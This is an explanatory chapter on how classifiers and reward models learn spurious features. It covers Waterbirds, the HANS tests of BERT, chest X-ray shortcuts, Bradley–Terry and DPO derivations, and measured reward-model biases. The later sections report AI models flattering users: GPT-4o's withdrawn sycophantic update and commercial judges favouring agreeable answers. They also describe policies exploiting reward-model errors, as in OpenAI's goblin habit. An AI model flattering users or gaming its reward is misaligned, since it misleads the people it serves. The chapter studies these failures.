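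The Waterbirds averages are so high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Half of the test images have a mismatched background, but waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a fall from 100% to 60% in this group's accuracy lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

Worst-group accuracy has a simple interpretation in terms of shift. Suppose the groups' shares change to any new values $q_g$, while the images within each group look the same as before. If $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, the new average satisfies

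$$\sum_g q_g A_g \;\ge\; \min_g A_g.$$

The worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest average accuracy that any change in the groups' shares can produce, which is 60% for the first Waterbirds network.

Part of the Waterbirds failure comes from class imbalance rather than the background. If the 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds in the training set, the set has about 1,120 waterbirds and more than three times as many landbirds. When a network can't make out a waterbird in a forest, both the trees and the larger number of landbirds in training make it more likely to predict "landbird".

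### Sentences that share their words

Language models show the problem in a purer form, because a researcher can write sentences in which a suspected rule always gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned three rules of thumb:

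- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor."
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced."
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

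These rules work well on the training data. MultiNLI has 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule, so both are right about 95% of the time they apply. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the rules. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could classify those correctly with another shortcut, labelling such pairs as contradictions. All these examples together make up less than 1% of the training set, so errors on them hardly affect the average loss.

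The test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, 10,000 for each rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The strongest model in the study was BERT, a language model that had learned from a large body of text before its training on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, was as follows.

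| | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The three other models in the study scored between 1% and 11% where the rules were wrong. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, although its average over the six cells, about 55%, could by itself be mistaken for guessing.

These sentences are also harder for people. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did equally well whether the rules were right (75%) or wrong (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' lopsided errors. (These figures exclude 105 of the 200 workers, who had failed at least one very easy control question.)

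BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It probably had the knowledge it needed for these cases, since other research had found that it could track the subjects of verbs well. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI did too little to train the model to apply this knowledge to inference.

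To test this explanation, they added 30,000 new sentence pairs from the same templates to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. This shows that the architecture can solve the task, but the model could also have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates held back. BERT's accuracy on one held-back type, sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", rose from 1% to 93%. But its accuracy on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow fell from 100% to 0%. The remaining passive examples in the added data all had hypotheses that did not follow, so the model had probably learned a new shortcut from them.

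### X-rays from the wrong hospital or too late

A medical model can learn to rely on a feature that is present only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many of the scans with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube can do well on these scans but miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need the diagnosis.

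Accuracy may not reveal this failure. Suppose a collection has 500 collapsed lungs, 400 of them with a tube, and 500 healthy lungs, ten of them with a tube. A classifier that looks only for tubes gets 890 of the 1,000 right. Now suppose an emergency department uses it on 1,000 untreated patients, 50 of whom have a collapsed lung. None of the 1,000 patients has a tube, so the classifier calls them all healthy. Its accuracy rises from 89% to 95%, while the share of collapsed lungs that it finds falls from 80% to zero.

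The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals fails for a related reason, and pooling data from different hospitals can hide the failure. If a dataset combines 1,000 scans from a hospital where 40% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from one where 2% do, a model that recognises only the hospital can rank every scan from the first above every scan from the second. Given one sick and one healthy patient drawn at random from the pooled scans, with ties broken at random, the model ranks the sick patient higher about 79% of the time. Within either hospital, it does so only 50% of the time, which is chance level, and it would do no better at a third hospital whose scans it could not match to either.

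### Accuracy on the line

With these failures in mind, one might expect a model's accuracy on familiar data to say little about its accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the opposite for many kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different one. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other, after stretching both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This makes a step from 98% to 99% count for more than one from 50% to 51%. The models fell close to a straight line:

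$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on old data}) + c.$$

Accuracy was often considerably lower on the new data, but models that did better on the old data also did better on the new. A line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new explained 99.6% of the variation between ImageNet models tested on a second set of pictures collected in the same way. For models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source only moved it along this line.

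One of the exceptions was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test how well models detect tumours. The new images came from a hospital that was not in the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the old data scored between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on the new hospital's images. Developers could not have predicted from accuracy on the old data alone which models would work at the new hospital.

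Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reported a consistent result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine algorithms on seven collections of data from different sources and found that careful ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed to handle changes in the data. If ordinary training is so hard to beat and better models do better everywhere, misleading features may not matter much in practice.

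Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these results come from the choice of test data. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that one such condition is for the link between the spurious feature and the label to reverse or become sufficiently weak.

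The two-feature model shows why the strength of the shift matters. Consider classifiers that predict "waterbird" when $x_c + t\,a > 0$, where $t$ is the weight on the background relative to the bird. Their accuracy on data with a match rate of $q$ is

$$q\,\Phi(1+t) + (1-q)\,\Phi(1-t),$$

which increases with $t$ as long as $t < \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. That limit is 1.47 at $q = 0.95$, 1.10 at $q = 0.9$ and zero at $q = 0.5$.

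| Weight on background, $t$ | Old data (95% match) | New data (90% match) | New data (50% match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 74% |
| 1.47 | 96% | 93% | 66% |

If the match rate falls only to 90%, the models that do better on the old data because they rely on the background still do at least about as well as the others on the new data. If it falls to 50%, the order reverses completely. Real models also differ in how well they recognise the bird, and better recognition improves accuracy on any data, which helps to produce a line. So models can show accuracy on the line while relying heavily on a shortcut, provided the shortcut still mostly works.

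Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited widely used benchmarks and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets came from DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled, and from WILDS, which includes Camelyon17 and the satellite images. The researchers also audited a set of two million online comments and found that spurious correlations were a concern for text as well.

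It is fair to call these benchmarks "misspecified" if the aim is to compare methods for avoiding shortcuts, since a test on which the shortcut keeps working can't distinguish a method that removes it from one that doesn't. The term is less fair if the aim is to predict performance in use. Someone who wants to know how well a satellite model will work in three years should test it on later satellite images, and if the results fall on a line, that is good news about this particular shift. The critique doesn't establish how often the shifts that developers meet are harmful.

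*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) suggests that harmful shifts can be present even where the line looks clean. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for subsets on which the usual pattern reverses, and found some, sometimes more than half of the new data, where models with higher accuracy on the old data had *lower* accuracy on the new. The column with a 90% match contains a small example. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, average accuracy rises from 84% to 93%, while accuracy on the mismatched tenth falls from 84% to 50%.

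Since their method looks for this pattern, it would probably find some subsets that show it by chance. Chance is less likely to explain all of them, given the size of the subsets and the researchers' report that the images in a subset have related content.

### Failures with other causes

A drop in accuracy on new data does not by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, sort the causes of distribution shift into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. Their example of selection bias is a classifier that learns chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. It may fail simply because it has never seen brushstrokes, even if it relied on nothing that people would object to. (It may also have relied on photographic texture, in which case both explanations apply.)

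If the groups are known, one can divide a drop in accuracy into two parts. Let $p_g$ and $q_g$ be a group's share of the old and new data, and $A_g$ and $A'_g$ the model's accuracy on it in each. Then

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,A_g \;+\; \sum_g q_g\,(A'_g - A_g).$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of a change in how often the background matches. The right-hand sum is the effect of changes within the groups, such as worse lighting. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of matching photographs right and 60% of mismatched ones, for an average of about 97%. At a new site, half of the photographs are mismatched and all are blurrier, and the two accuracies fall to 94% and 55%, for an average of 74.5%. Of the total drop of about 22.6 points, the changed proportions account for 17.6 and the blur for 5, so a better camera would recover only 5 points.

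This division has limits. If the new site also has more waterbirds, the left-hand sum combines the effects of label shift and the broken link, so the comparison should keep the classes in the same proportions. The effect of a spurious feature that nobody has thought of will appear in the right-hand sum, where it looks like ordinary difficulty.

Difficulty and spurious features are hard to separate on real images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each test image a confusion score, based on the probabilities that models assign to the classes. Shifted test sets contained more images with high scores, and this accounted for much of the fall in accuracy. But the paper also links high scores to spurious cues. Some images have a background strongly associated with one wrong class, as the sea is with ships, and others have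 features weakly associated with several classes. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped with the second kind. It would probably help less when all the networks have learned the same strong association.

Even a reversed line, where models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data, can have another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and *nuisance features*, which don't help to predict the label, can together be enough to produce it. A model can fit wrongly labelled examples by putting small weights on many nuisance features. Those weights may do little harm until the features vary more than they did in training. Sanyal and colleagues add that spurious features can make this worse by making models rely less on the core features. The kind of errors a model makes is often a better clue to the cause than the size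 of the drop in accuracy. In HANS, nearly all the models' mistakes were the ones that the three rules predict, whereas noise or blur would have produced a more even mixture.

### Large pre-trained models

Most large models now learn from broad collections of text or images before developers adapt them to a task, but the evidence that this prevents the failures above is mixed. BERT still adopted the rules that HANS tests despite its pre-training, though it did somewhat better than the older models on two of the three. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks with ImageNet pre-training followed a clearly different line from the others when recognising animals photographed by new wildlife cameras. On the satellite images they stayed on the same line, and on Camelyon17 pre-training did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable. Training on much larger collections has not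 removed the dependence on backgrounds either, since CLIP was among the 35 models that all lost accuracy when Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto unrelated scenes.

The two-feature model suggests that broader training data should help when the added data break the link between backgrounds and birds. Suppose half of the training photographs come from a second source where backgrounds are unrelated to birds. The overall match rate in training falls from 95% to 72.5%, and the best classifier for the mixture puts much less weight on the background. Its accuracy rises from 66% to 81% where the link is absent, but falls from 96% to 92% on the original source because it makes less use of a cue that works there. If the second source had the same link as the first, the best classifier would stay the same, however many photographs were added.

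*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on mixes of ordinary questions and questions with a misleading cue, varying the share of misleading questions from 0% to 100%. They then tested the models on types of spurious correlation that were left out of the training set. As the share of misleading questions rose, both models improved on these unseen types, so they had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore, but both got worse on ordinary questions.

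The researchers suggest that the models may have been using shortcuts to do well on the ordinary questions, which would fit the calculation above. Another possible explanation is that the models had less practice with ordinary questions, because each misleading question replaced an ordinary one. An experiment that adds misleading questions without removing any others could distinguish between these explanations. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

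## How reward models learn biases from human comparisons

A reward model can learn misleading features from people's comparisons, much as a classifier learns them from labels. It also creates a further problem because it affects which answers the policy writes next, whereas the bird classifier had no effect on where ducks swim.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

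$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and train it to output a single number. For each comparison, with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. This is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, with the difference between two scores as the margin. The causes of shortcuts in classifiers, including simplicity bias, can therefore affect reward models too.

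The formula converts how often people choose one response over another into a difference between the two scores. Suppose people choose a bulleted list over equally good prose 65.5% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the list higher by $\log(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$. The difference is the same whether everyone slightly prefers lists or about two thirds of people always choose lists and the rest never do.

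In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train the policy $\pi$ to produce answers with high scores while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same language model before this stage of training. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a simple form:

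$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes their difference. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the loss

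$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

A policy trained with DPO thus has an implicit reward model, which can learn the same biases as an explicit one.

### Five biases

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far reward models rely on five features that people might not want them to reward: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. When the question is about the benefits of exercise, for instance, the answer with jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic answer congratulates the user on an insightful question. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

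The researchers used counterfactual pairs, with 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for precise answers.

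GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original answer. Both rewrites therefore carried any traces that GPT-4o's rewriting leaves, so those traces could not explain a difference in score.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. Most of the judges were online workers in the United States and Britain. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which required specialist knowledge.

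The four open reward models tested were all trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. On average over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

This average combines very different results. Reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often; the two conflicted on only 12.6% of pairs. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the two conflicted on more than half of the pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would conflict on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' scores gave essentially no information about which uses of jargon people would accept.

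Reward models were no more sycophantic than people, who chose the agreeable answer about half the time. But three commercial language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time when asked to judge the pairs directly. Developers who replace human judges with a language model may therefore add a bias that the people did not have.

Some of the measured conflict is probably noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 0.75. The judges scored 0.72 on length and 0.74 on sycophancy, but the comparison is inexact because they could also declare a tie. Even a perfect model of the average person would often disagree with the majority of such noisy votes. The overall rates are more reliable, because random votes would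 push them towards 50%. The 33.7% rate for length, from about 90 usable pairs, is roughly three standard errors below 50%, so people did tend to choose the shorter answers.

The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, possibly in part because of its format. In the example that the researchers print in full, the vague answer is a series of points with headings and the specific answer is prose. If many of the pairs were like this, some of the models' apparent preference for vagueness could come from their much stronger preference for structure.

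### From the training data to the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to find out where these biases came from. When only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

They also calculated the correlation between the difference in a feature between two answers and which answer was chosen. On the rewritten pairs, this correlation averaged −0.12 across the five features for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. They conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data.

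The jargon figures suggest a somewhat different explanation. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the training comparisons, and the reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, so they did not exaggerate the pattern in their data. People chose jargon in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. In ordinary answers, jargon probably accompanies expertise, and people may choose the answer for the expertise. If so, the reward models learned to give credit for the jargon itself, and they still did so when the rewriting added jargon without expertise, which people mostly rejected. The background classifier fails in the same way when someone pastes a duck into a forest.

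Structure is different, because people liked it in the rewritten pairs as well. A reward model that favours lists therefore matches people's recorded preferences. Anyone who objects to it must argue that those preferences are a poor guide, for instance because it would be tiresome if a chatbot turned every explanation into a list.

This analysis covers only the four reward models. It can't explain the sycophancy of the three commercial judges, which have other training data.

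### Two sources of spurious weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a mathematical account of how such weight arises in DPO. They describe each answer by a list of features, some core and some spurious, and study a *log-linear* policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of weights. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and $\tilde\theta$ the change in the weights since the reference model. The DPO loss then becomes

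$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi\big),$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between answers.

At the start of training, $\tilde\theta$ is zero and every comparison has the same influence. The first step moves the weights in the direction of $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers are longer on average, length gets a positive weight immediately.

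To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues assume that the margins $\beta\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ stay small, so that they can replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 as long as the margin is between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, training then stops when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

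With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the solution for the spurious weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The numerator contains the two sources of spurious weight. One is a mean difference, $\mu_s \neq 0$, such as chosen answers being longer on average. The other is a correlation with the core feature, $\Sigma_{cs} \neq 0$, such as better answers tending to be longer. By the theorem, if either is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly.

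When a spurious feature accompanies quality but has the same average in chosen and rejected answers, the minus sign means that the second source gives it a negative weight. For example, if better answers tend to be longer, yet chosen answers are on average no longer than rejected ones, people must prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, so length gets a negative weight. Moya and colleagues describe this source as weight leaking from the core features to the spurious ones, which suggests instead that a spurious feature gains credit by accompanying quality.

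The exception for exact cancellation is also important. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by quality alone, and quality is one of the reward model's features. If good answers tend to be long, chosen answers will still be longer on average, so both sources are present. But the two terms cancel, because length doesn't help predict people's choices once the regression includes quality.

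The table gives three cases with $\beta = 1$. Differences in quality and in length each have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Quality has a true weight of 0.4 in people's choices.

| | Mean difference in length | Learned weight on quality | Learned weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge by quality alone, and the model observes quality exactly | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| People also give length a weight of 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
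| People judge by quality alone, and the model observes quality with noise of variance 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The top and bottom rows have the same mean difference in length and the same covariance between length and quality, yet only the bottom row has a spurious weight. In practice, then, it matters whether people respond to the feature or the model measures quality imperfectly. The bottom row repeats the result for noisy photographs of birds, where least squares used the background because the bird was unclear. Imperfect measurement is probably the more common situation for reward models, since length is easy to recognise but recognising a correct answer can require as much knowledge as writing it.

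One simulation by Moya and colleagues comes close to the top row. The simulated people judged by the core features alone, but the spurious features were correlated with the core ones. The spurious weights rose above their predicted values early in training, then drifted down, but were still too high when training ended. The researchers attribute this to margins that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation. Stopping training early could therefore leave a model with spurious weights that longer training would have reduced.

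### More comparisons from the same source

More data would not change any of the weights in the table, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Moya and colleagues make this precise by dividing a model's shortfall on new data into two parts. The *estimation* part comes from the limited sample and shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. The *shift* part is the gap between the best weights for the new data and the best weights for the training data, and it does not change as comparisons are added.

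If the core features behave as before, the change in the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct choice is roughly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{new}} - \mu_s^{\text{old}}\big).$$

The spurious weight does no harm while the mean difference stays the same, and the harm grows in proportion to any change in that difference. For example, a model might learn from programmers whose correct solutions are longer than their incorrect ones. It would then do badly on beginners' work if their incorrect solutions are longer.

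The formulas apply only to log-linear policies with small margins, so the researchers also trained a language model with DPO on invented choices between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and three other attributes merely went along with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer followed quality, and 64% when the relation was reversed. In a separate test with small neural networks, accuracy under a reversed relation levelled off at about 25% however many comparisons the networks had. (Adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels raised it to about 70%.)

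These experiments show that the mechanism can operate in settings the linear theory doesn't cover, but not how much of the bias in real reward models it causes, because the researchers decided in advance which features were spurious and how strongly they correlated with quality.

### Optimisation creates its own shift

Training a policy against a reward model changes the data that the reward model scores, as the researchers did deliberately in the hotel experiment. The reward model learned from answers written by earlier models, but the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the reward model increasingly scores answers of the kind to which it already gives high scores.

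Suppose the reference model writes lists in 20% of its answers, and the lists are as good as the prose. The reward model learned from people who chose lists over prose 65.5% of the time, so it scores lists 0.64 higher. Suppose also that one answer in 10,000 uses an odd phrasing that the reward model scores 2 points too high. The table shows how common lists and the odd phrasing become under the best policy for different values of $\beta$, treating each case separately and all other answers as equal.

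| | Lists | Answers with the odd phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 0.01% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 32% | 0.07% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 47% | 0.5% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 76% | 23% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99% | over 99.9% |

The list example shows that a reward model can cause trouble even when its scores are accurate. The scores correctly reflect that people choose lists about two times in three, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy produces almost nothing but lists. About a third of the original choices went to prose, and the people who made them now hardly ever get it. This happens because the policy maximises the score rather than matching the proportions in which people choose, so even a small constant advantage in the score favours lists every time.

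The odd phrasing shows why errors can go unnoticed. If the reference model wrote all the answers in a collection of 80,000 comparisons, only about 16 of the 160,000 answers would contain the phrasing. Mistakes on such rare answers would hardly affect the average loss or the accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet with a small enough $\beta$, nearly every answer that the policy writes contains the phrasing. Training shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas a change of hospital or camera would expose such errors only by chance.

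A larger $\beta$ limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy gains from what the reward model got right. Real training only approximates the best policy, so the percentages illustrate only the direction of the effect. DPO has the same optimum, and its standard form uses a fixed set of comparisons, so people never get to compare the new policy's answers and object to the lists.

### Goblins

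OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an odd phrasing spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. When staff checked for verbal habits, they found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and nobody was very worried at first.

Mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

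The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, so they might have produced the goblins without the reward. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. In the terms used for the bird example, playfulness was the core feature, and goblins were a spurious feature that often came with it.

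OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same relative amount. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one setting can easily do so in the other. Creature words started from a much lower level outside the Nerdy setting, but ordinary responses are so numerous that they still accounted for a third of all mentions.

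OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop made things worse. The reward favoured some answers with creatures, so the model produced more of them. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this made the habit stronger. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

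OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and removing the source of a bias does not remove it from data that a model has already written. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding product telling the model not to mention them.

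The evidence for the reward's role is fairly good, because comparing answers to the same task holds most other things fixed. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker, because OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the reused answers, which would test it directly. OpenAI also doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward, so the preference for creatures may have come from human comparisons, from a language model acting as judge, or from something else.

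### Quick approval and considered judgement

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing doubtful ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

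The two senses of "human preferences" can conflict within the same person. Someone who has just read a chatbot's warm endorsement of a business plan may sincerely give the response a thumbs-up. The same person might say, if asked, that a chatbot should not praise bad plans, and might regret the rating after losing money. A reward model that predicts the thumbs-up is right about the recorded preference, and more ratings of the same kind would only make its prediction more accurate.

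Asking for more careful judgements may help. The online workers in the sycophancy experiment had to justify each choice in writing, and they were about evenly divided between the agreeable and the neutral answers. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, who can rate their own conversations with one click. The workers were judging flattery meant for someone else, which is presumably easier to resist.

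### What the base model contributes

A reward model can also have biases that it did not learn from the comparisons. It usually starts out as a language model trained on a large amount of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it keeps some of the biases it learned from that text.

This work builds on an earlier method that gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and records the model's score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. In the earlier study, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

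Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with *agency* (individual achievement) and *communion* (relationships with others). Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as we would expect if the rankings reflect something like values and not just familiarity with certain words. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

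The same difference already existed in the language models from which these reward models had started, both before and after their makers trained them to follow instructions. To measure it, the researchers reversed the reasoning behind DPO. If a reward can turn one model into another, then the ratio of the two models' probabilities reveals what that reward would have to be. For a token with probability $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama, they used

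$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The factor in front of the log-ratio keeps meaningless tokens from dominating. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a score of only 0.0000035, while one that rises from 10% to 30% has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.22. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

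To see whether comparisons can remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. On the Skywork data, the difference shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. On a second dataset, about 100,000 comparisons seemed to be enough to remove most of it. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Two publicly available reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developer had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

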